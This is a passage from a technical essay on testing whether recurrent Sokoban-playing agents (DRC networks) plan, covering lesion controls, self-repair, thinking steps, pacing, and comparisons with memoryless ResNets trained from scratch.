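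Trying more than one replacement value, such as zero, the mean and a recomputed value, is worthwhile because it shows how much the choice affects the measured drop in performance. If the drops differ widely, a single figure would be misleading, and the experimenter should report the range.

### Too much damage and too little

A lesion overstates the network's dependence on a component when it gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. Training did not constrain how those layers respond to such inputs, so the lesion may disrupt abilities that never relied on the missing information. Interventions that add a signal have the same problem. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the DRC's activations to change its plan, strong edits could make the network act randomly and weak ones could fail to change anything, so they had to search for an intermediate strength.

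When other parts of a network compensate for a removed part, the drop in performance understates how much the network relied on that part. This compensation is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes it in language models, where later layers compensated for a disabled layer without any further training.

There are two reasons to expect a DRC to repair itself after a lesion. First, it has many channels for the same job, including 20 that represent where boxes will go, although there are only four directions, so silencing one may do little. Second, the board is always visible, so the network can work out a lost plan again. Something similar happened when Taufeeque and colleagues forced the DRC to follow a worse plan. Once they stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. A lesion applied only once may therefore miss a real dependence.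 The experimenter needs to repeat the lesion at every time step and consider whether the second and third ticks can restore what it removed before the first.

Both errors can occur in the same experiment, and they may not cancel out. A 40-point drop could include 20 points of unrelated damage, or self-repair could have hidden 20 points of a 60-point dependence.

### Lesions of equal size elsewhere

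One way to estimate unrelated damage is to lesion an equally large part of the network that shouldn't matter for the ability being tested. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the DRC's 96 channels into 59 path channels, which represent the future movements of the boxes and the agent, and 37 others. They then removed long-term information from each group by recomputing its channels at every step.

| Channels lesioned | Number | Drop in solve rate | Approximate lesion cost |
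|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 44 points |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 32 points |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 8 points |

The drops appear to be percentages of the original solve rate, because the researchers report the fall to zero as a 100% drop. The approximate losses in the last column are based on the intact network's solve rate of about 77% on medium levels.

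Removing long-term information from 37 path channels did about four times as much harm as removing it from 37 other channels, so the damage doesn't depend only on how many channels the researchers disturbed. There is also little sign of self-repair on this scale. The randomly selected path channels made up 63% of all path channels and caused 72% of the damage, so the 22 untouched ones didn't make up for much.

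The other channels can be important even if the drop here is small. They include the eight that pass the next move to the final network, and editing those eight changes the agent's move about 99% of the time. But they need only recent information, which they can still recompute under the lesion. The experiment shows which channels have to store information over several moves, and those are largely the ones that represent future paths. That is much better evidence of a stored plan than a drop after wiping the whole memory would be. The figures come from one trained network, although the researchers found similar channels in four others.

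The effect of a random control can vary a lot. Bush and colleagues added signals to the DRC's activations to make it choose a longer route, and compared these with random signals of similar strength. For the agent's own route, the signals added to the third layer worked 98.8% of the time, while the random signals worked 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five attempts. An experimenter who tried only one random signal could have concluded that random signals do nothing or that they work quite well. Control lesions need to be chosen at random several times for the same reason.

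### Graded lesions

An experimenter can also vary the size of the lesion, either by multiplying the carried state by a number between 0 and 1 or by resetting it every twenty moves, then every ten, every five and so on. If performance collapses after even a small lesion, the network is probably fragile. If performance declines gradually and the levels that need the longest plans fail first, lost planning is a more likely explanation.

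Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the DRC's recurrence by different amounts rather than removing it. They used zigzag levels, which have an obvious but long route through a series of alleys. The original network solved these on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger ones, even with extra thinking steps. Activity in its path channels faded as the path grew longer. When the researchers multiplied the recurrent weights that maintain and extend these paths by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. Larger increases could make the plan unstable, so that the network got stuck on a wrong path while activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

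The same adjustment could serve as a lesion. Multiplying those weights by 0.9, then 0.8 and so on should shorten the longest path the network can represent. If the network can still represent short paths and the agent otherwise plays sensibly, the experimenter will have weakened planning in particular.

### Retraining only the readout

The readout is the last part of a network, which turns its internal activations into an answer or a move. After a lesion, the rest of the network may still contain the right information, but in a form that the readout no longer decodes correctly. To test this, the experimenter retrains only the readout, with the lesion in place. If performance recovers, the rest of the network still contained the information.

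Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, used this control on a network loosely modelled on two parts of the brain. It has a recurrent core of 64 units and a feedforward module that reads the core's state and the current input, then adds a correction to the core's next update. The network learned two tasks on strings of zeros and ones. In delayed matching, it had to report whether the last digit matched the one a given number of steps earlier. In parity, it had to report whether the last N digits contained an odd or even number of ones.

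The researchers then silenced the module's correction. Accuracy fell by 0.37 on delayed matching and by 0.45 on parity, where it was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Retraining the readout recovered some of the loss on delayed matching with longer delays, but very little on parity. So the main problem was that the core's activity no longer contained the answer in a form that a simple readout could use, not that the readout was mismatched.

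This lesion removed a feedforward module and left the recurrence in place, so it doesn't directly test the role of memory. It may also have given the core unfamiliar input. The core's weights had developed alongside the module's corrections, so suddenly setting these to zero could have disrupted its activity even if the corrections contained little information. Replacing them with their mean would help to test this. Voce and colleagues conclude that the trained network depended on the module, which seems right, but the tasks don't require it. Purely recurrent networks with about as many parameters, trained without the module, learned more slowly but managed delays nearly as long, about 31 digits compared with 35.

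Retraining the final network of a lesioned DRC could hide the damage, because that network contains about 0.8 million of the DRC's 1.29 million parameters, enough to learn new habits of play. Training a much smaller readout would be safer. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final network with a simple 135-parameter readout that chose the same move 78% of the time on medium levels. An experimenter could train one readout like this on the intact DRC and another on the lesioned one, then compare how well they play.

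### What a loss of planning should look like

If a lesion has removed planning and little else, the agent should still handle short-term play competently, such as walking around walls, pushing boxes onto nearby targets and avoiding obvious traps like corners. It should fail on levels where a move that looks good now causes trouble much later. If the lesion has caused general damage, the agent should do worse on all levels, including those that take only a few pushes.

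Comparing levels with short and long solutions can mislead, because a damaged network can fail more often on the long ones even if the damage has nothing to do with planning. Suppose the network has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake on every move, whatever the situation. It will complete 0.99²⁰ = 82% of levels that take 20 moves, but only 0.99⁸⁰ = 45% of those that take 80.

The timing of the mistakes is more informative. A constant error rate spreads them over the whole level, but an agent that can't look ahead should make many of them early, by placing a convenient box too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in an intact DRC. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it had no thinking steps. A lesion that disrupts planning should cause the same kind of error on levels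 that the network used to solve.

Bush and colleagues built a set of levels that could serve as a test, with 80 levels for each corridor length of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. As in their other corridor levels, the tempting first push onto the target at the entrance permanently blocks the corridor. The DRC needed more time when the corridor was longer.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Ticks completed before the first move |
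|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 3 |
| 6 squares | 1 | 6 |
| 10 squares | 2 | 9 |
| 14 squares | 3 | 12 |

The agent needed about one more thinking step for every four squares added to the corridor. In the longest levels, probes showed that this was because the planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent gave up the tempting push once the path reached the entrance. A general loss of skill wouldn't produce such a regular relationship between corridor length and thinking time.

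The obvious use of these levels, resetting the memory to see whether the agent fails, would confirm that the code works but reveal little about the network if applied at the first move. The network has no earlier computation to erase at that point. If it normally starts from zeros and the lesion also inserts zeros, the intact and lesioned networks will make the same first move. They can differ only if both get thinking steps before moving. Even then the outcome is predictable, because a network that is reset at every step repeats the same three ticks and gains nothing from the extra steps.

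Partial lesions are more interesting because their outcome isn't fixed in advance. An experimenter could give the agent five thinking steps while removing long-term information from the path channels, then repeat the test with an equal number of other channels. If the path-channel lesion brings back the tempting push in long corridors but not in short ones, and the other lesion doesn't, that would be strong evidence that the network uses the extra time to extend a stored plan. The experimenter should score only the first push, so that later mistakes don't affect the result. It would also help to make a copy of each level with a second entrance to the corridor, so that the tempting push does no harm. An agent that had lost only its ability to look ahead should still solve that copy.

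### Changing the plan instead of deleting it

Lesioning a channel can show that a network needs its contents, but showing what those contents mean requires editing them. If high activity at a square means "push the box right from here", adding that activity should make the agent push the box right. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 moves, counting an edit as successful if it could make the agent take a different move that they had chosen. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels affect the agent's behaviour only when it isn't pushing a box. Earlier edits based on probes worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively.

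They also intervened in the process that erases blocked paths by changing the negative activation at a wall to positive on one large level. The network kept the blocked path and tried to connect its plan through the wall. They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. The intervention kept that part of the plan active 85.1% of the time in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but only 48.9% of the time in the channels for nearer moves. The researchers suggest that negative activation has other uses in those channels, such as suppressing a competing route. Their account of how the network discards bad paths is therefore better supported for distant moves than for nearer ones.

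Another experiment used the carried state to change which route the network preferred. A box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. The researchers started the network with both routes partly encoded in its carried state. When each route had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The network thus takes the route that connects first, even if it is longer.

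### Giving the network more time

Thinking steps are the reverse of a lesion, because the experimenter adds computation and checks whether play improves. They disrupt the network less than a lesion does, since the network keeps all its parts and receives a normal picture. Even a picture that doesn't change between steps is probably familiar, because the board stays the same whenever an agent walks into a wall.

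Guez and colleagues gave five trained DRCs up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level and tested them on the same 5,000 medium levels. The networks solved about 5% more levels with the extra steps. An ordinary LSTM, whose layers don't preserve the layout of the board, didn't improve. It had memory too, so memory alone isn't enough to benefit from extra time. The network must also have learned a computation that gives better results when it runs longer.

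In the later replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%. The benefit was greater on levels with longer solutions, but performance fell slightly beyond sixteen steps. That many steps may take the network into states it rarely reached in training, as a lesion can.

The gain of about 5% measures only the value of extra time beyond what the network already gets, so its small size doesn't rule out that the network relies on planning over time. The DRC can get more time on its own. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every move lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning within the first five moves.

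Their probes showed that the network's plan was poorer than usual when a cycle began and improved about 60% faster during cycles than at comparable moments in other levels. This fits the idea that the agent is gaining time to think, but a poor plan also has more room to improve, so it might improve faster anyway. Two other experiments are more convincing. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of its early cycles. In the other experiment, when the network was about to begin a cycle, the researchers replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 moves as it would have after the cycle, so in those cases the cycle's effect came from the extra time rather than the moves.

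They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still. When standing still was penalized less than moving, the networks stood still more, but the total time they spent on cycles and standing still stayed about the same. Training seems to have taught the network to wait when its plan isn't ready, although some cycles are probably accidents.

Pacing makes the results of memory lesions harder to interpret. If an agent paces because its plan is unfinished, and the experimenter wipes the plan after every move, the agent may pace until time runs out and fail the level without ever making a bad push. This failure would still reflect a dependence on memory, but it would exaggerate how badly the network plays when it has to choose each move from the current board alone. Experimenters should therefore count levels where the agent runs out of time separately from levels that it makes unsolvable.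 They could also block moves that merely return the agent to an earlier position, and measure how much of the lesion's effect on performance remains.

### Recurrence without planning

A network that needs many rounds of computation, and improves when it gets more, may still not be planning. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks on easy problems such as small mazes, then ran them for more iterations on harder ones. As Taufeeque and colleagues note, Knutson and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that such networks generalize poorly and don't implement correct algorithms. If Knutson and colleagues are right, a network can succeed on larger mazes without having learned a general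 method of finding routes.

Dead-end filling is a recurrent procedure that can also solve a maze, and it never considers a sequence of moves. On each pass, it fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the exit. Filling a square may turn the next one into a dead end, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. If the maze has no loops, the remaining squares form the route from start to exit.

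Each pass needs only a square and its immediate neighbours, which suits a convolutional network. A blind alley 30 squares long takes 30 passes to fill. With fewer passes, the procedure would fail on mazes with long alleys but still solve those with short ones, and extra passes would let it solve the long ones again. The procedure only removes squares until one route is left, without generating possible routes or comparing where they lead, yet these are the results one might expect from a planner.

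The DRC also erases blocked paths, so the case that it plans rests on its ability to build particular routes and choose between them. Dead-end filling can't make that choice. In a maze with a loop, it may leave two routes to the exit, because neither contains a dead end. An experimenter testing whether a recurrent maze solver plans should therefore include mazes with several open routes of different lengths. The experimenter could then look for competing routes in the network's activations and test whether strengthening one changes the path it chooses.

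## Training networks without recurrence or memory from the start

The result of training networks without memory from the start depends a great deal on the choice of memoryless network. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, found that training without memory lowered the Sokoban solve rate by 92 percentage points in one-layer networks but by only 4 in eight-layer networks.

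### Choosing the reduced network

An experimenter can remove a DRC(3,3)'s repeated ticks, its carried state or both, and most of the options change something else as well.

| What the experimenter removes | Network to train | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Carried state | DRC(3,3), reset before every move | Very little |
| Repeated ticks | DRC(3,1) | A third as much recurrent computation per move |
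| Repeated ticks | DRC(9,1) | Three times as many recurrent weights |
| Both | DRC(9,1), reset before every move | Three times as many recurrent weights, some of them idle |
| Both | ResNet | Most of the design |

Resetting the state throughout training is the cleanest way to remove memory, because the architecture stays the same. It still puts the memoryless network at a small disadvantage. After a reset, the forget gate has no old cell state to keep, so in a network with one tick per move, the gate never does anything and about a quarter of each recurrent layer's weights have no effect.

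In a one-tick network, a reset also clears the pooled summaries that carry information quickly across the board. Guez and colleagues found that a DRC without these summaries learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. However, their network had memory and could spread information over several ticks. An experimenter training a one-tick memoryless network would do better to let each layer pool the output of the layer below.

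A ResNet has no idle parts but differs from a DRC in other ways, so it makes sense to train both a ResNet and a reset DRC. If both fall short of a DRC that keeps its memory by a similar amount, the lack of memory is the likely reason. If only the reset DRC does badly, the reason is probably that its design suits a network with memory.

### Why parameters and computation can't both match

Two networks built from ordinary layers can't have both the same number of parameters and the same computation per move if only one of them reuses its weights within a move. A fair comparison would seem to require matching both quantities.

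Suppose each layer has p weights and takes c operations to run once. A DRC(D,N) then has Dp weights in its recurrent layers and uses DNc operations per move. A feedforward network with L such layers has Lp weights and uses Lc operations per move. The two have the same number of weights if L = D and use the same number of operations if L = DN, so both match only if N = 1.

A feedforward convolutional network with as many weights as the recurrent part of a DRC(3,3) does about a third of the computation, regardless of how wide its layers are or how they are arranged. This is because a convolution uses each weight once at every grid position, so on a grid of fixed size, computation is proportional to the number of weights.

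Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet that use about the same amount of computation per move. The DRC's three recurrent layers have about 0.45 million weights, which the network applies three times per move at each of 100 positions (the 8×8 playing area and its outer wall), for about 134 million multiplications. The ResNet has about 1.43 million convolutional weights and applies them once at each position, for about 143 million multiplications. Because it applies its weights only once per move, the ResNet needs about three times as many convolutional weights to match the DRC's computation.

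Which network looks better can depend on whether the networks are matched by parameters or by computation. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers that reuse their layers did better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary ones with the same amount of computation. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that efficient use of parameters doesn't guarantee efficient use of computation. Its recursive model used computation efficiently on mazes, but needed more computation to gain accuracy on Zebra puzzles.

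To isolate the effect of reusing weights, researchers tend to give the networks they compare the same amount of computation. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) counts how many times a network runs a block of layers and gives every network the same number of runs. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) applies this rule to Sudoku, comparing a network that reuses its layers with a feedforward network that has 42 distinct blocks. This gives the feedforward network every chance to do well, which is sensible when testing whether the task can be done without recurrence.

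Matching parameters instead tests whether running the same weights again improves results. *Reshape and Recur* (2026) compares recurrent networks that process sequences with a network of six separate blocks, which has more parameters, and with a network that has the same number of distinct blocks as they do, which has the same number of parameters but does less computation. Running a single block six times instead of once improved the average result by 5.6% on one dataset and 4.5% on another.

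To test a DRC(3,3) without repeated ticks in Sokoban, an experimenter could train both a DRC(3,1) and a DRC(9,1). If the DRC(3,1) does worse than the DRC(3,3) and the DRC(9,1) doesn't, the network needs nine layers' worth of computation, but the layers don't have to share weights.

Even equal parameter counts can be misleading when the designs differ, because the networks may have very different numbers of units. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026), a study of networks that control the bowing of a simulated string, compared six architectures with between 1,362 and 1,410 parameters each. At that size, one standard recurrent design could have only 17 units, while a simplified version of it could have 76.

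### Data, tuning and repeated runs

Other things are easier to match. Both networks should train on the same levels for the same number of steps, with the same rewards and time limits. The experimenter should also put equal effort into tuning each network's training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. Using the same settings for both isn't enough if the experimenter chose them by testing only one network.

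Guez and colleagues tuned the settings for their DRC on Sokoban, and for the ResNet they tried several architectures and kept the best. Taufeeque and colleagues tuned one set of settings on both the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, then used it for all their networks. That is fairer than tuning on only one, although the compromise may not suit either network perfectly. The best approach is probably to give each network the same number of trial runs, choose its settings on validation levels, and then retrain it with those settings from new random weights.

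The fresh runs matter because the best run of a large search is partly lucky. Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings for one of their comparison networks and plotted the average of its five best runs. For most other networks, they averaged five runs with identical settings. Picking the best runs favours the comparison network, which makes its poor result in Sokoban more convincing. Using the same method for the network expected to win would be a problem.

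Experimenters sometimes give both architectures the same random seeds, the numbers that determine their starting weights. This doesn't create matched pairs, because the same seed produces unrelated weights in networks of different shapes. The bowed-string study found that even the same architecture and seed gave different networks on different kinds of processor. Experimenters should therefore treat the runs as independent samples and report how much they vary.

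Training should continue until both networks have stopped improving, which is hard to judge from a learning curve. Experimenters usually lower the learning rate towards zero over a planned number of steps, so performance levels off at the end whether or not the network could have learned more. A better test is to train new networks on a schedule twice as long and see whether they do better.

### The original Sokoban comparison

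Guez and colleagues compared their DRC(3,3) with several other networks on the unfiltered levels. The flat LSTM in the table also has three layers and three ticks per move, but its activations form a list rather than a grid.

| Network | Memory | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | yes | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | no | 14% | 96% |
| CNN (a plain convolutional network) | no | 25% | 92% |
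| Flat LSTM | yes | 5% | 74% |

The ResNet, trained without memory from the start, scores 66 points below the recurrent network after 20 million steps and 3 points below it after a billion. An experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that networks without memory can hardly play Sokoban. The CNN also led the ResNet early in training, but the ResNet later overtook it.

Recurrence by itself achieves little in this game. The flat LSTM has both memory and repeated ticks, but it finished 22 points behind the ResNet, which has neither. A layout that matches the board seems to matter more than recurrence. Guez and colleagues also tested three networks with the structure of a planning algorithm built in, and none did better than the ResNet. The best of them, I2A, solved 84% of levels.

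I2A had solved 90% in its original study. Guez and colleagues attribute the difference to details of training, such as the use of a fixed set of levels. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky, since the same design scored 6 points lower when another team trained it slightly differently. That drop is twice the gap between the DRC and the ResNet. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a very different kind of Sokoban network that solved 96% of levels after a billion steps. The paper compares this with the DRC's 99% and suggests that the DRC's main advantage is its ability to store intermediate calculations between moves. That could be right, but the comparison can't show it because the two networks differ in many other ways.

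The parameter counts in the original study are also misleading. Guez and colleagues list 2.0 million parameters for the DRC(3,3) and 52.6 million for the ResNet, which would mean that the DRC outperformed a network 26 times its size. When Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt the networks, they counted 1.29 million and 3.07 million. The original team confirmed to them that the architectures were comparable in size and that some of the published numbers were typographical errors. The ResNet layer sizes that Guez and colleagues describe also add up to about 3.2 million parameters. The DRC therefore outperformed a network between two and three times its size, which is a much less striking result.

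### Removing the repeated ticks but keeping memory

A DRC(9,1) passes information through as many layers per move as a DRC(3,3), but without repeated ticks. Based on the parameter counts in the replication, it would have about 2.2 million parameters, compared with 1.29 million for the DRC(3,3).

On unfiltered levels, Guez and colleagues found that the DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good. When they trained both networks directly on medium levels, the DRC(9,1) solved 94% after a billion steps and the DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%, so the network without repeated ticks did 2.5 percentage points better. Networks can evidently do without repeated ticks if they have enough layers and keep their memory. The DRC(9,1)'s extra weights may account for its lead, and testing a DRC(3,1) would help show how much they contribute.

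The opposite design, DRC(1,9), did worse than the other two in the original study. Bush and colleagues also trained DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) for 100 million steps each, and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels while the DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. All three designs do nine layers' worth of computation per move, so the DRC(1,9) probably does worse because it has so few weights.

Bush and colleagues found plan representations in both of their networks. In the DRC(9,1), they could read planned box movements from layers 6 to 8 and the agent's planned route from layers 8 and 9. Changing these activations could steer the agent. The network took more moves to arrive at a plan than the other two designs, which makes sense if it refines the plan only once per move. Training without repeated ticks therefore slowed the plan's development but didn't prevent the network from learning to plan.

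None of this tests memory, but the memoryless DRC(1,1) used to filter the medium levels provides a small test. It solved almost as many easy levels (around 95%) as the much deeper ResNet.

### How the medium levels were selected

A level entered the medium set only if this DRC(1,1) failed to solve it ten times. If the network solves a level with probability p on each attempt, the level gets in with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. A level that the network solves half the time has about a 0.1% chance of getting in, compared with 35% for one that it solves a tenth of the time. The set therefore consists almost entirely of levels that this network fails to solve.

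Guez and colleagues don't discuss how much this handicaps other memoryless networks, and the size of the effect is unknown. It should be large for another shallow memoryless network and smaller for a ResNet, which is deep enough to avoid some of the same mistakes. The hard set is selected against a DRC(3,3) with memory as well, so it would be more convincing if the DRC did better on that set.

An experimenter could measure the effect by building a new set from levels that a trained ResNet fails ten times. If the DRC's advantage is much larger on the original medium set than on the new one, the filter accounts for part of that advantage. The experimenter could instead sort levels by a measure that doesn't depend on any neural network, such as the length of the shortest solution. Taufeeque and colleagues have released solutions from the search algorithm A*, which would make this fairly easy.

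### The replication

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet on unfiltered levels for 2 billion steps, and tested them on unfiltered and medium levels during training. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training steps | Unfiltered: DRC(3,3) | Unfiltered: ResNet | Gap | Medium: DRC(3,3) | Medium: ResNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4 | 87.8 | 7.6 | 47.9 | 18.6 | 29.3 |
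| 500 million | 97.9 | 93.1 | 4.8 | 66.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 95.4 | 3.8 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 20.4 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 97.9 | 1.4 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 17.2 |

At the end of training, the ResNet solved 1.4 percentage points fewer unfiltered levels than the DRC and 17.2 points fewer medium ones. The DRC had almost no room to do better on the unfiltered levels, so the gap there could hardly be large. The wider gap on medium levels is therefore weak evidence that memory matters most when a level calls for planning. The ResNet failed three times as many unfiltered levels as the DRC (2.1% against 0.7%), but only 1.7 times as many medium ones (40.6% against 23.4%). By that measure, its disadvantage was smaller on the harder levels, even though the medium set was selected to be difficult for a memoryless network.

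An experimenter comparing networks at different levels of difficulty should therefore report failures as well as the difference in points. Using many narrow bands of difficulty would also help, as would giving most weight to the bands where neither network scores close to 0% or 100%.

The final gap on unfiltered levels is 14 of the 1,000 test levels. The researchers trained five networks of each kind, but the table gives figures only for the one of each kind they selected for study. They found the original results difficult to reproduce. Their learning curves for the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with those of Guez and colleagues, but their curve for DRC(1,1) was not, and training was less stable. In their version, DRC(1,1) did worse than the ResNet on medium levels despite having memory, so a comparison using DRC(1,1) as the full network would have shown better performance without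 memory on those levels.

### Letting the depth change

A memoryless network may need more layers than one that can spread its work over several moves. Anokhin and colleagues tested this in Sokoban by training networks with between 1 and 16 layers. One group carried its state from move to move, while the other started afresh each time. Every network ran only once per move. For a given amount of computation, the researchers could use a few layers with a lot of parallel computation in each, or many layers with less. They trained each network for 50 million steps and repeated every run three times.

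The results for their largest budget show how strongly depth affects the drop in performance from retraining. For each depth, they tested the arrangement that had earned the most reward in training.

| Layers | With memory | Without memory | Retraining cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% | 92 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% | 46 |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% | 20 |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% | 4 |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% | −4 |

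Retraining the best network with memory, which has four layers, with its state reset lowered performance by 20 points. The gap between that network and the best memoryless network was only 5.7 points (98.7% against 93.0%). The second figure is closer to the value of memory for the task, because it allows the memoryless network to compensate in another way, while the first describes the effect of removing memory from one particular design. The gap between the best networks with and without memory was larger at smaller computation budgets, at 18.1 points for the smallest and 9.9 for the middle one.

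At 16 layers, the networks without memory did better by 4.4 points, with three runs of each kind. The standard deviations between runs were 3.8 and 0.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, using √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs. The difference is twice its standard error, which suggests that it isn't due to chance but isn't conclusive with so few runs. Anokhin and colleagues think that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train, because the training method has to trace the effects of each weight back through many layers and moves. If so, the drop at 16 layers comes from this difficulty in training and not from a defect of memory itself.

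The memoryless DRC(1,1) solved around 95% of easy levels, while Anokhin and colleagues' one-layer networks solved under 5% with any budget, so a lack of computation can't be the main problem. Guez and colleagues may have trained their network for much longer, but the most likely reason for the difference is the final network that chooses the move. In the DRC, it has separate weights for every square, so it can relate a box in one corner to a target in another. In Anokhin and colleagues' design, it receives only summaries pooled over the whole board, and a single layer that processes only neighbouring squares can't capture much about how distant objects are arranged. If this is right, a detail unrelated to memory accounts for most of the 92-point drop.

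Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their recurrent layers may favour the networks with memory. To check, they also trained networks built from simpler layers, where the networks with memory differed only in having one extra connection that brought back the final activations from the previous move. The networks with memory again needed fewer layers.

### Working out what a gap means

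A network trained without memory may do worse because it is incapable of doing better, because it learns more slowly, because the experimenter tuned it badly, or because it generalizes poorly from the levels it trained on. Experimenters need to check these possibilities before they can reasonably ask whether the network plays worse because it plans less well.

Slower learning is the easiest to check, by training for longer. In Boxworld, a puzzle about collecting keys in the right order, Guez and colleagues' DRC solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps while their best ResNet solved about 50%, but several kinds of network eventually came close to 100%. In the Sokoban replication, the ResNet took 2 billion steps to reach the 97.9% that the DRC had reached after 500 million. The ResNet was still catching up on medium levels, where it gained 9.4 points during the last billion steps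 while the DRC gained 6.2.

Comparing the networks at equal skill is more informative than comparing them after equal training. The DRC after 100 million steps and the ResNet after a billion both solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels. At that point, the DRC solved 47.9% of medium levels and the ResNet solved 50.0%. When both solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, the DRC solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet solved 59.4%. The 17-point gap at the end of training shrinks to 7 points in one comparison and disappears in the other, so the ResNet's slower learning seems to explain more than half of the gap. This estimate is rough because it relies on one network of each kind, and the DRC's learning rate was still high at the points compared.

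To test whether a network without recurrence or memory fails because it lacks capacity, the experimenter can enlarge it in different ways. Anokhin and colleagues' memoryless networks improved greatly with more layers even when total computation stayed the same, so the shallow ones had been limited by too few sequential steps. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) included a check of this kind, planned before the experiment. It compared a language model with added recurrence to two models that answered directly, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. If the larger of these had done as well as the recurrent model, extra parameters could have substituted for repeated computation. The recurrent models performed better overall, but the paper notes that training history and computation at test time were not matched.

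Another test of capacity is to train the reduced network to copy good moves. If it then plays well, it has enough capacity, so its earlier failure must have come from learning by trial and error. The moves should come from a search algorithm rather than from the network with memory, because that network sometimes walks in a circle before setting off. A memoryless network can't reproduce this reliably because it can't tell its first visit to a position from its second.

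A network that generalizes poorly does better on its training levels than on new ones. Guez and colleagues found that the size of this gap can depend heavily on the network when there is little training data. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). Both networks have memory, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of memory, but a ResNet and a DRC could differ in the same way. If the reduced network does well on its training levels and badly on new ones, the experimenter should add more levels before concluding anything else.

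Poor tuning is the hardest possibility to rule out, since untested settings might always work better. The experimenter can at least check whether the gap persists across a range of learning rates, and whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range tested. Large differences between runs are another warning sign. If one memoryless network in five comes close to the full network's score, the others probably failed to train.

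If a gap remains after all this, the experimenter can take networks of equal skill on ordinary levels and test them on corridor levels and on the harmless copies with a second entrance. A memoryless network that fails only the levels with one entrance is worse at looking ahead, but it may still plan over shorter distances. One that passes both versions may have learned to recognize blocked corridors by their shape. In either case, the experimenter would have to examine the network's activations to find out whether it plans.

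## When the retrained network plans in its layers instead

A network trained without recurrence may still learn to plan, because a deep stack of layers can do the computation that repeated ticks would do. If it plays almost as well as the recurrent network, that may be because both networks plan.

### Turning ticks into layers

Take a DRC(3,3) whose memory is reset before every move. Given an encoded picture i of the board, its three ticks are

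s₁ = f(0, i), s₂ = f(s₁, i), s₃ = f(s₂, i),

where f is one pass through its three layers. An engineer could write these passes out as a single stack of nine layers, with the fourth and seventh layers using copies of the first layer's weights, and so on. Skip connections would bring the picture to every pass. This is a feedforward network, and it would choose exactly the same moves as the original. Researchers call the procedure unrolling. In general, T ticks of a network with D recurrent layers unroll into T × D feedforward layers.

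Each layer of an ordinary feedforward network has its own weights, so the three uses of f become three different functions, f₁, f₂ and f₃. Training could in principle make these functions identical, so the feedforward network can compute anything the reset DRC can. It can therefore run a limited number of planning steps in one pass, if training finds the right weights.

The retrained network does lose three things, the first of which is weight sharing. A DRC uses the same weights at every tick, so it only has to learn once how to extend a planned path by one square. A feedforward network has to learn that rule separately in every layer that uses it. This may be one reason the ResNet learned Sokoban more slowly than the DRC, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

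A feedforward network also can't take extra steps when a level requires them. The DRC needed about twelve ticks, or 36 sequential layers of computation, for the longest corridor levels. A feedforward copy of the procedure would need all 36 layers, would run them even on trivial boards, and would have no extra layers for a longer corridor.

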